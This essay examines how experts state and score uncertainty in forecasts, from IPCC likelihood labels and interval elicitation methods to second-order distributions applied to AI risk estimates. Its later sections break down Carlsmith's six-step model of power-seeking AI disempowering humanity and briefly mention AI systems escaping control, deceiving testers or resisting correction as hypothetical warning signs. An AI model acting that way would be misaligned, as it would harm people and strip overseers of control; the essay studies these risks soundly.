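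The IPCC had itself confused lack of knowledge with low probability. In 1995 it conceded that ignorance limited its ability to quantify the risk of a West Antarctic ice sheet collapse, then in the next sentence called the likelihood of a major resulting sea-level rise by 2100 "low". Kopp and colleagues say that the first three IPCC reports treated rapid ice loss as improbable when it was really ambiguous. In the fourth report, in 2007, the panel declined to give a likely range for sea-level rise at all. Some people praised this as courageous, but users who needed a number could still take one from a table that left out rapid changes in ice flow. According to *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales*, the IPCC has repeatedly raised its estimates of the likelihood of large-scale tipping events, so the early estimates had little resilience.

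Readers have also misunderstood the likelihood scale. In 2013 the panel gave "likely" ranges for sea-level rise. The scientists who wrote that chapter meant a probability of about 66%, although the official definition is at least 66%. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these ranges without help from an IPCC author. Four took "likely" to mean 90%, and one used the official definition. If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two sides, a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall would put the chance of a rise above the range at 17% on the intended reading and 5% on the common misreading.

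### Trading precision for confidence

The two scales are hardest to interpret when they appear together, which happens often, as Dethier (2023) points out. The 2013 report states with high confidence that the planet would "likely" warm by between 1.5 and 4.5 °C eventually if carbon dioxide doubled, and with medium confidence that warming above 6 °C is "very unlikely". "Likely" means a chance of at least about two thirds, so the first statement implies, with high confidence, that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is at most about a third. The second puts that chance at no more than 10%, with medium confidence.

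Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a way to make such pairs consistent. Scientists would sort the candidate probability distributions into tiers by plausibility. Suppose the most plausible tier contains two distributions, which put the chance of exceeding 6 °C at almost 0% and just under 10%. The scientists could then report 0–10% with medium confidence. If the second tier adds three distributions that go as high as 30%, they could also report 0–30% with high confidence. Each higher level of confidence includes all the distributions from the level below, so the range cannot narrow as confidence rises.

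*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique, objects that scientists seldom have such a set of distributions and have no principled way to rank the ones they have. A published distribution often rests on one type of evidence, such as ancient climates or modern temperature records, so it doesn't represent anyone's overall belief. The paper also rejects the idea that higher confidence reflects more evidence, because the scientists have the same evidence whichever range they report.

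Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defend the trade-off in their reply, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They attribute the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the panel's work, and add that their proposal doesn't depend on any specific procedure for producing confidence judgements. The critique seems right about evidence, but that doesn't rule out the trade-off, because a wider range makes a weaker claim, and people can be surer of a weaker claim on the same evidence.

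The labels can still mislead, as with sea level in the panel's 2021 report. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the report, explain that it combined several projections by taking the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd. If one method gives 0.5 to 0.8 meters and another gives 0.6 to 1.0, the combined range is 0.5 to 1.0, which has at least a 66% chance under each method. The report gave one combined range with medium confidence, based on two groups of ice-sheet models, and a wider one with low confidence, which added a model of collapsing ice cliffs and a survey of expert judgement.

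Here the wider range has the lower confidence, the reverse of what Helgeson, Bradley and Hill propose. The confidence label describes the evidence for the added methods, not the chance that the range contains the truth. An AI survey that asked respondents to rate their confidence in a range would have to specify which of these they should rate. A clearer version would ask each expert for two ranges, one they think most plausible and one they would be very surprised to abandon after more study.

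### How far the comparison with AI holds

The climate experts judged a common list of events with a common driver, temperature. Kriegler and colleagues still changed the definition of the El Niño event partway through and left experts to guess what temperatures would do after 2200. But AI surveys have a much bigger problem with definitions, because "doom" and AGI mean different things to different people. If one expert gives a lower probability of 5% for extinction and another gives 20% for loss of control, the average isn't a lower bound on the probability of any one event.

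The climate experts also disagreed about mechanisms, but they could usually name the process in dispute. They disagreed about how much meltwater under Greenland's ice would speed its slide into the sea, and how much floating ice shelves in West Antarctica hold back the ice behind them. Researchers can test such claims against satellite measurements and traces of earlier warm periods, and can put the disputed quantities into a model. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* ran a model with 11,000 combinations of uncertain values for each temperature path, and counted how often at least one of four systems tipped. The result is a single probability, which doesn't show how much the answer depends on the values the modelers considered plausible. AI risk has no widely accepted model of this kind, and experts don't even agree on whether better benchmark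 scores are evidence that human-level AI is near.

Climate scientists' wide ranges are therefore no guide to how wide AI experts' ranges should be. The lower-bound method could still work for AI if every expert judged the same narrowly defined event under the same conditions. LEAP's scenarios of slow and rapid progress are the closest equivalent in AI to levels of warming, but experts may disagree more about what counts as rapid progress than about what counts as 3 °C.

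Combining AI risks would be harder, because a single disaster might count under several of the Delphi study's 24 risks, and nobody has estimated how much they overlap. If the experts had given a lower probability for each risk, the only safe lower bound on the probability of at least one catastrophe, without an estimate of the overlap, would be the largest of those 24 numbers. If more than half the experts gave a lower end of zero for every risk, the most cautious weighting would give a bound of zero, as it did for low warming, and only the upper ends of their ranges would show how worried they were.

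## Why stated ranges come out too narrow

Nobody can check whether the climate scientists' ranges were wide enough, because each one is for the probability of a single event. Researchers can check ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and they usually find them too narrow, an error that Moore and Healy (2008) named overprecision. The standard test asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain it less than half the time.

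Overprecision seems to shrink as the stated confidence falls, and 50% ranges can even be too wide. This is somewhat reassuring about LEAP, which collects 25th and 75th percentiles, but less so about the AI Impacts surveys, which ask for the years by which a milestone has a 10% and a 90% chance of happening.

### The form of the question

The way researchers ask for a range strongly affects its width. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that asking for the lower and upper ends in separate questions made people slightly less overprecise than asking for the whole range at once. They suggest that two questions make people search their memory twice and so find more varied evidence. People were also much less overconfident when they chose between two answers and said how sure they were.

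An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern describes a comparison in which people gave 80% ranges. The ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people stated the range directly and 57% of the time when they stated each end separately. Both forms ask for the same thing, so part of the apparent overconfidence must come from how the question is asked. The AI Impacts question about dates asks for its three years one by one, so it resembles the second form, which gave better results.

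Soll and Klayman conclude that hit rates are low mainly because people's ranges are systematically too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. If people's errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range that narrow would contain the truth 39% of the time.

Inconsistent widths can also lower the hit rate. Suppose someone's 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. On a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 94%. The average is 71%, because widening a range gains fewer hits than narrowing it by the same amount loses. A hit rate a little below the stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a person's ranges are generally too narrow.

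### The doubt that people leave out

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* describes three experiments on quantities that vary by chance and that people know little about. Participants gave distributions that roughly matched the chance variation, but did not widen them to allow for their own lack of knowledge.

Suppose someone forecasts the noon temperature on a day next May in a city they have never visited. The temperature there varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the forecaster's guess at the average has a standard deviation of another 4 °C. The combined standard deviation is 5.7 °C (the square root of 4² + 4²), so an 80% range should extend about 7 °C either side of the guess. A forecaster who allows only for the daily variation will give a range of about 5 °C either side, which will contain the temperature 64% of the time.

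This forecaster leaves out ambiguity. An AI expert might make the same mistake by choosing one model of AI progress, working out how much the date could vary within it, and forgetting to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. The expert could then give a narrow range despite knowing very well that the model is doubtful.

### Spreading 100% over all the outcomes

One proposed remedy is to divide all the possible answers into bins and ask people to spread 100% among them. In experiments for a dissertation, Haran found that ranges derived this way contained the true answer significantly more often than ranges people stated directly or built from separate 5% and 95% values. The usual explanation is that the bins make people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

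Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point to another possible explanation. People who see eight bins may feel they ought to put something in each, even those they consider impossible. This would widen their implied range without making them any less sure of their best guess.

To separate the two explanations, Hu and Simmons ran ten experiments in which they asked everyone for a best guess, had some people also fill in bins, and then asked everyone the same questions about their confidence in the guess. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. On average they gave themselves a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but they were right 37.7% of the time. Fans who had filled in bins put their chance of being right about 4 percentage points higher than fans who had not.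 In another, 1,816 people predicted other participants' preferences, such as the share who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. Filling in bins again raised confidence by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether people did it before or after guessing.

A further experiment found no effect, but across the ten studies the bins usually raised confidence. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, and they conclude that assigning probabilities to outcomes seems to reinforce what people already believe. In most of the experiments where they checked, the bins still produced wider ranges than a direct question, as Haran had found, so the two measures of confidence moved in opposite directions.

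The football experiment also tested whether the width of a range predicts how people bet. Each fan could stake a 20-cent bonus on being within five points. Fans who said they were more confident were more likely to take the bet (correlation 0.28). The width of a directly stated 90% range was almost unrelated to betting (correlation −0.05), which is a problem for anyone who wants to use width to measure how unsure an expert feels.

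The participants were members of the public, and AI experts may use bins more carefully. A survey that only needs ranges that contain the true answer often enough might still prefer bins, since stated ranges tend to be too narrow and bins widen them. But the extra width is not good evidence that filling in the bins made anyone less sure.

### Asking for the confidence last

Another approach lets experts state their own confidence level. In a 3-point question, the researcher sets the level, such as 80%, and the expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. The 4-step version asks for the same three values, then asks the expert how confident they are that the range contains the true value.

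Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the 4-step question in three studies. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the hit rate for 80% ranges was 68.1%, which is still too low but far higher than for most direct questions. In the two studies that compared the formats, the 4-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the 3-point one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be almost nothing or very large.

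Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that cannot be compared until someone converts them to a common level. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, do this by stretching each side of the range in proportion:

new end = best guess ± (distance from best guess to old end) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

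Suppose an expert's best guess for the arrival of human-level AI is 2035, with a 50% confidence range of 2030 to 2045. Converting this to an 80% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. The lower end moves from 5 years before the best guess to 8, and the upper end from 10 years after it to 16, so the new range is 2027 to 2051.

The formula assumes that a range's width is proportional to its confidence level. At 100% confidence, the same expert's range would be 2025 to 2055, which rules out any later date. With a bell curve, the multiplier for converting a 50% range to an 80% range would be 1.9 instead of 1.6, and its upper end would be 2054. Hemming and colleagues say that more elaborate methods make little difference to the charts they show participants, who can correct a converted range that does not match their beliefs.

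The choice of method would matter more for AI dates, because some forecasters think human-level AI might come very late. Daniel Kokotajlo's range for superintelligence, for example, ends in 2195, and stretching a short range linearly would not reach that far. An expert who thinks the milestone may never happen might be unable to give a latest year. A survey could avoid both problems by also asking how likely the milestone is to arrive by each of a few fixed years.

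### Discussing before answering again

Hemming and colleagues used the 4-step question as part of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first look into each question and answer it privately. They then see their group's anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and what the question means, and privately answer again. Finally, the researchers average the group's answers, without requiring the experts to agree.

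The researchers tested the protocol by asking 76 participants to forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 of the participants stayed for the second round. The work took five weeks and required only a conference call, email and electronic forms. The true values of 13 of the quantities became known within months.

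In the first round, the typical participant's 80% ranges contained 69% of the true values. After the discussion, 45 people changed at least one range. Their hit rate, the share of true values inside their ranges, improved for 25 people, worsened for 8 and stayed the same for 12. The median width did not change, so the gains came mainly from shifting ranges rather than widening them. The typical group's hit rate, based on its averaged ranges, rose from 69% to 77%.

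With 13 questions, that rise is one extra hit, from 9 to 10. Even a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges has about a 25% chance of 9 or fewer hits in 13 independent questions. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so the improvement might have come from the second try alone.

The discussion did catch misunderstandings. One participant, who had confused starfish density with the percentage of coral cover, changed a prediction of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. Discussion might also have clarified LEAP's question about AI in schools, which forecasters read in opposite ways.

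In the reef study, self-rated expertise and years of experience did not predict who would be accurate. The clearest difference was between men, with a typical hit rate of 61%, and women, with 81%, although women also gave somewhat wider ranges. Soll and Klayman also found substantial differences between male and female judges. Mostly male AI survey samples may therefore be more overprecise than mixed ones, though the reef evidence comes from a single study.

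Averaging experts' ranges gives a range as wide as their ranges are on average. If three experts give 2028–2034, 2031–2040 and 2036–2050, the averaged range runs from about 2032 to 2041, or just under 10 years. The smallest range that covers all three is 2028–2050, or 22 years. Park and Budescu tested both methods and two others on data from earlier experiments, and report that combined ranges can be less overconfident than individual ones. In the reef study, averaging made the best guesses more accurate but left the first-round hit rate at 69%. Combining the answers of all 58 participants did no better than combining those of groups of five to nine.

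### Scoring a range

Hemming and colleagues scored hit rate and width separately, and either is easy to game on its own. An expert who gives absurdly wide ranges for eight questions and absurdly narrow ones for two will have a hit rate of 80%. The interval score combines the two measures. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the true value with probability 1 − *α*, the score is:

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the true value misses the range)

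Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so each year by which a range misses the date adds 10 points to the score. Suppose Ana gives 2027 to 2051 for human-level AI and Ben gives 2030 to 2040. If it arrives in 2035, Ana scores 24 and Ben scores 10, because both ranges contain the date and Ben's is narrower. If it arrives in 2043, Ana still scores 24, but Ben scores 10 + 10 × 3 = 40.

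This is a proper scoring rule for the same reason as LEAP's penalties for percentile answers. Extending the upper end by a year always adds one point to the penalty and removes 10 if the milestone comes later, so experts do best by giving their true 10th and 90th percentiles.

The interval score does not work for a range around the probability of a single event. Suppose an expert says that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is between 1% and 10%. By 2050 a catastrophe will either have happened or not, so the range can only be scored against 100% or 0%, and both lie outside it.

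The score, where lower is better, would also reward a dishonest answer. With probabilities measured from 0 to 1, an expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% expects a score of about 0.64 from a range of 1% to 10%, but 0.5 from a range of 0% to 0%, which would mean the catastrophe is impossible. Attempts to reward honest doubt about single events therefore use choices between bets instead.

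Researchers can check many probabilities at once by counting whether events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on such a check of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The check covered crowd forecasts, and individual forecasters could be overprecise even if their errors cancel out in the crowd's forecast.

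### Weighting experts by test questions

In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst decides whose ranges to trust by asking the experts test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

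The calibration score measures how far the results depart from those shares. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of test questions, *p* is the share of answers that should fall in a band, and *s* is the share that did. The analyst converts *T* into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. For 20 test questions, with misses divided equally between the two sides, it works out as follows:

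| True answers inside the 90% range | Answers in the four bands | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 16 of 20 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. An expert with 14 hits has a calibration score hundreds of times higher than one with 10, and narrower ranges are unlikely to make up the difference. People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value less than half the time, so the method can leave many experts with almost no influence.

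Cooke and Louis Goossens compared Cooke's method with simple averaging, and Cooke's method scored higher in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens judged the combined forecasts by the product of calibration and information, the same quantity that sets the weights. That may have favored Cooke's method. Hemming and colleagues combine Cooke's weights with the IDEA protocol. This requires extra questions because the protocol's 4-step format doesn't record how an expert divides the probability outside the range between its two sides.

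Cooke's calibration score also assumes that the test questions are independent. Calleo shows that when the questions share a common cause, well-calibrated experts can look badly calibrated, because one surprise makes them miss many questions. In simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

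An expert's errors on test questions about AI are likely to be correlated. If the expert underestimates how fast language models will improve, that one mistake will make the forecasts for many benchmarks too low at once.

### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides such a test. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities that the two main groups gave to results AI later achieved.

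| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on each side. If the percentages are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, three of the four results fell outside the typical superforecaster's 80% range, and only the Olympiad result fell outside the typical expert's.

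Overprecision is only one possible reason for these misses. A range of the right width can also miss if its center is wrong, and all four surprises were in the same direction. They also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic about AI progress, but these results cannot show whether their ranges would be too narrow on other subjects.

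The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

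Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for long-term catastrophes. Weighting forecasters by Cooke's method would therefore have done little to settle the disagreement between the superforecasters, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, and the experts, who gave 3%. The correlation might have been stronger if more questions had been resolved, or if their outcomes had depended more on the things that determine whether AI is dangerous.

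More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

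## Second-order distributions and the Carlsmith estimate of AI risk

No scoring rule can give experts an incentive to report an honest range around the probability of a single event. Researchers can still ask experts in a survey how unsure they are, and the fullest answer is a second-order distribution, which spreads 100% across the possible values of that probability.

Ana and Ben both said 10%, Ana after long study and Ben after very little. Suppose that the 10% is now the chance, in any one year, that an AI system escapes its operators' control and causes $100 million of damage. This chance is the same every year, but neither expert knows exactly what it is. Ana's doubt about it follows the distribution Beta(10, 90) and Ben's follows Beta(0.5, 4.5). The density of a beta distribution at a value *p* is proportional to:

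*p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1)

The two numbers in brackets are *a* and *b*, and the average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), which is 10% for both experts. The sum *a* + *b* acts like years of experience. Ana's belief is like that of someone who has seen 10 accidents in 100 years, and Ben's is like that of someone who has seen half an accident in five years.

| Annual chance of an accident | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
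| Below 5% | 3% | 49% |
| 5% to 15% | 91% | 27% |
| Above 15% | 6% | 24% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 9.7% | 5.2% |

A year with an accident adds 1 to *a*, and a year without one adds 1 to *b*. After a year with an accident, Ana's estimate rises to 11 ÷ 101, or about 11%, and Ben's rises to 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25%. After a year without one, Ana's estimate falls to 9.9% and Ben's to 8.3%.

They also disagree about the coming decade, even though, as seen from today, they agree about each individual year. Ana gives a 63% probability of at least one accident in ten years, and Ben gives 45%. Both expect one accident on average, but Ben thinks there will probably be none, and that there may well be several if there are any.

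### Getting the distribution out of an expert

The simplest format uses bins. The survey lists the ranges in the table's first column, and Ben fills in 49%, 27% and 24%. A real survey on risk would need narrower bins near zero, since 0.1% and 4% are very different risks but both fall in Ben's lowest bin. People may also put some probability in every bin just because it is there, as Hu and Simmons suspected.

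The expert uses sliders to set the average and then how concentrated the distribution is, while the program redraws the curve. This takes little effort, but an expert with no firm idea of the shape may accept whichever curve the program draws.

A survey can also ask for quantiles and fit a beta distribution to them, as LEAP does. Ben might give a median of 5% for the annual chance, a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 14%. The beta distribution that best fits these three answers has *a* near 0.5 and *b* near 4.5.

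Ben's answers don't specify how the top quarter of his probability is distributed, which affects the average as well as the variance. If he spreads his probability evenly between the values he gave, his average is 7.5% when the top quarter ends at 20% and 17.5% when it ends at 100%. Fitting a curve fills in the top quarter without Ben's input, so a survey should also ask for his point probability and show him any mismatch with the fitted average.

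A harder problem is deciding what quantity a second-order distribution describes. Accidents that recur have a long-run rate, which experts can be unsure of, but extinction has no such rate. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) suggests thinking instead about the probability one would reach after six months' thought. Being 50% sure that this later probability would be above 90% makes more sense than being 50% sure that one's present probability is above 90%.

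A beta curve also can't represent some beliefs. A forecaster who thinks the risk is either about 20% or about 70%, depending on which theory of AI is right, needs a distribution with two humps, which a beta curve cannot have between 0% and 100%. Other experts resist the exercise. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, some feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly conveys more precision than they have. A second-order distribution makes this worse, because Ben, who distrusts giving one probability, has to give a distribution over many.

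### Six steps to 5%

Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is the best known of those that include their working. Carlsmith wrote it in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It covers existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power, where an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

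| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
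| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith lists several reasons to distrust the product of the six probabilities. People who assign probabilities to many steps may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to put any step close to 100%, in which case every extra step lowers the result. As a partial check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but doubted that this helped much, having grown used to thinking in six steps. The 5% also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point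 or two.

Few forecasters have come as close as Carlsmith to publishing a measurement of how resilient their own probabilities are. Low and high values for the steps in the argument gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. By May 2022, about a year after publication, it was above 10%.

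An estimate that looks more precise can be just as unstable. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* builds its estimate from eleven claims about AI. A year earlier, the same forecaster first got 37.5%, which seemed too high, and discounted it to 3.38%.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and many of them gave their own probabilities for the six steps. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, compares a power-seeking AI to China, a powerful agent whose aims differ from other countries' but which is kept in check by competition and correction. This comparison supports lower probabilities for the fourth and fifth steps. Other reviewers thought the structure pushed the overall estimate down, because it assumes that catastrophe happens only if all six steps occur.

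Moderate disagreements about individual steps produce a large disagreement about their product. A reviewer who accepts four of Carlsmith's values but raises the third and fifth from 40% to 80% gets about 21%, while one who lowers those two to 20% gets 1.3%.

### A distribution for every step

Alex Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* replaced the single value for each step with a distribution. The method comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien life when reasonable guesses suggest there should be plenty. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's steps but dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that someone builds AGI.

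A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the picks together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Multiplying the typical answer for each step had given 18.7%.

A simpler case shows why so many products are small. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a true probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others, then each step averages 60%, and the product of the six averages is 4.7%.

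| Steps at 90% (the rest at 30%) | Chance of this | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 in 64 | 18% |
| 4 | 15 in 64 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 20 in 64 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 15 in 64 | 0.7% |
| 0 or 1 | 7 in 64 | 0.2% or less |

The median product is 2.0%, less than half of 4.7%, because a step at 30% halves the product while a step at 90% raises it by only half. The mean of the products is still exactly 4.7%, because the rare large values make up for the many small ones. When steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so uncertainty about each step lowers the median without changing the mean.

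In Bates's data, the mean of the 5,000 simulated products was 9.65%, and multiplying the six average answers directly gave 9.74%. The simulation was needed to find the shape of the distribution, but not its mean.

The median also depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. Suppose instead that humanity is safe only if six safeguards all work, each with a chance of either 30% or 90%. The mean chance of safety is 4.7% and the median is 2.0%, so the median risk is 98%, above the mean risk of 95.3%. In a model that lists what must go wrong, the same uncertainty about the steps puts the median risk below the mean.

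### Which average counts

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, not the arithmetic mean or the median. It comes from converting each product into odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. Some forecasters prefer this average for combining different people's predictions, and there is evidence that it does this well. Readers of the essay objected to using it to summarize one person's uncertainty.

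One of them described two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and nobody knows which. A player who needs two heads is therefore equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance. A bet that pays $80 for two heads and costs $20 otherwise is worth taking, because the player wins 25% of the time and gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds for 1% and 49% is about 9%, and a player who used that as the chance of winning would turn the bet down. Similarly, Ben should use 10%, the mean of his distribution, for a single bet about next year's accident, although he thinks the true chance is probably lower.

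Bates accepted that there was a case for the mean, and replied that the essay was about the distribution, not any summary of it. That is fair, but the distribution has a weakness too, because choosing each step's answer from a different respondent assumes that a person's answers to the six questions are unrelated. If an optimist gives 10% on all six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures include several of the optimist's answers, each of which cuts the product by 90%.

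Real respondents are less extreme, but the effect remains. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was about 17%, so mixing answers across respondents had removed nearly half of it. A few very low answers also strongly reduced the geometric mean, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% after Bates dropped the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question.

A more basic difficulty with treating the 5,000 products as a second-order distribution is that each respondent gave one number per step, so the spread shows how much respondents disagreed with each other and not how unsure any of them was. Bates had chosen not to collect distributions, and some respondents complained that they could not express a belief with two humps. Others answered 0% or 100%, which the method can't handle, so Bates changed these to 1% and 99%, which made an answer of 100% count as less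 certain than one of 99.9%.

### Decisions that depend on the spread

Ana and Ben can now decide whether a company should use an AI system that earns $12 million a year. An accident would cost $100 million, so with a 10% chance of one, the expected loss is $10 million and the expected profit is $2 million. If the company will scrap the system after one year and the experts care only about expected profit, both should say yes, and Ben's greater doubt makes no difference.

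Monitoring matters if the company can reconsider every year. After one accident, Ana still expects a profit of about $1.1 million and continues. She would need to see at least three accidents before stopping. Ben expects a loss of $13 million a year after the same accident and stops. Ben should therefore insist on a reliable system for detecting accidents from the start, while Ana could do without a report on the first year.

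Waiting matters if the decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the company must either commit to the system now for ten years, or spend the first year on a sealed trial, in which accidents are as likely but harmless, and then decide whether to commit for the other nine. Ana would commit now, for an expected profit of $20 million, because no trial result would change her mind and the lost year would cost her $2 million. Ben would run the trial. There is a 90% chance that it passes without an accident, after which he would expect about $3.7 million a year, and if there is an accident he would cancel. His expected profit is $29.7 million with the trial and $20 million without it.

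A study that revealed the exact annual chance before the company started using the system would also be worth different amounts to the two, about $3.9 million to Ben and about $0.5 million to Ana. Most of its value to Ben comes from the possibility that the true chance is far above 12%, the point at which the system starts to lose money.

In all these cases, Ben's doubt matters because he will learn something before a later decision. If he had to decide once and for all, with no trial or study, he should do the same as Ana. Extinction is a difficult case because nobody can learn from watching it happen. Ben would have to learn from earlier signs, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist correction. If those signs would come too late, or he doesn't know how to read them, the width of his distribution has no practical use.

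Bates similarly argues that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The most informative step in the survey was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about one half and experts at about three quarters, which accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' totals. Bates's recommendation makes sense if the disagreement is about a fact that research could settle. But if the answer depends on choices that governments and companies have yet to make, spending money on influencing those choices may do more good than spending it on predicting them.

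### Keeping the digits

Lewis advises forecasters to report resilience, so Ben should say 10% and add how far that estimate might move. He can also express this as a standard error, which would be about 12 percentage points for Ben and 3 for Ana. Either figure should include only changes that come from learning about the question. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* excludes, for example, the small chance that a brain injury changes the forecaster's belief.

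Lewis objects to rounding as a way of expressing doubt because it discards information, and the errors carry over into later calculations. If we round each of the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate to the nearest 25%, the values become 75%, 75%, 50%, 75%, 50% and 100%. Their product is 10.5%, about double the original, although no step moved by more than 10 points.

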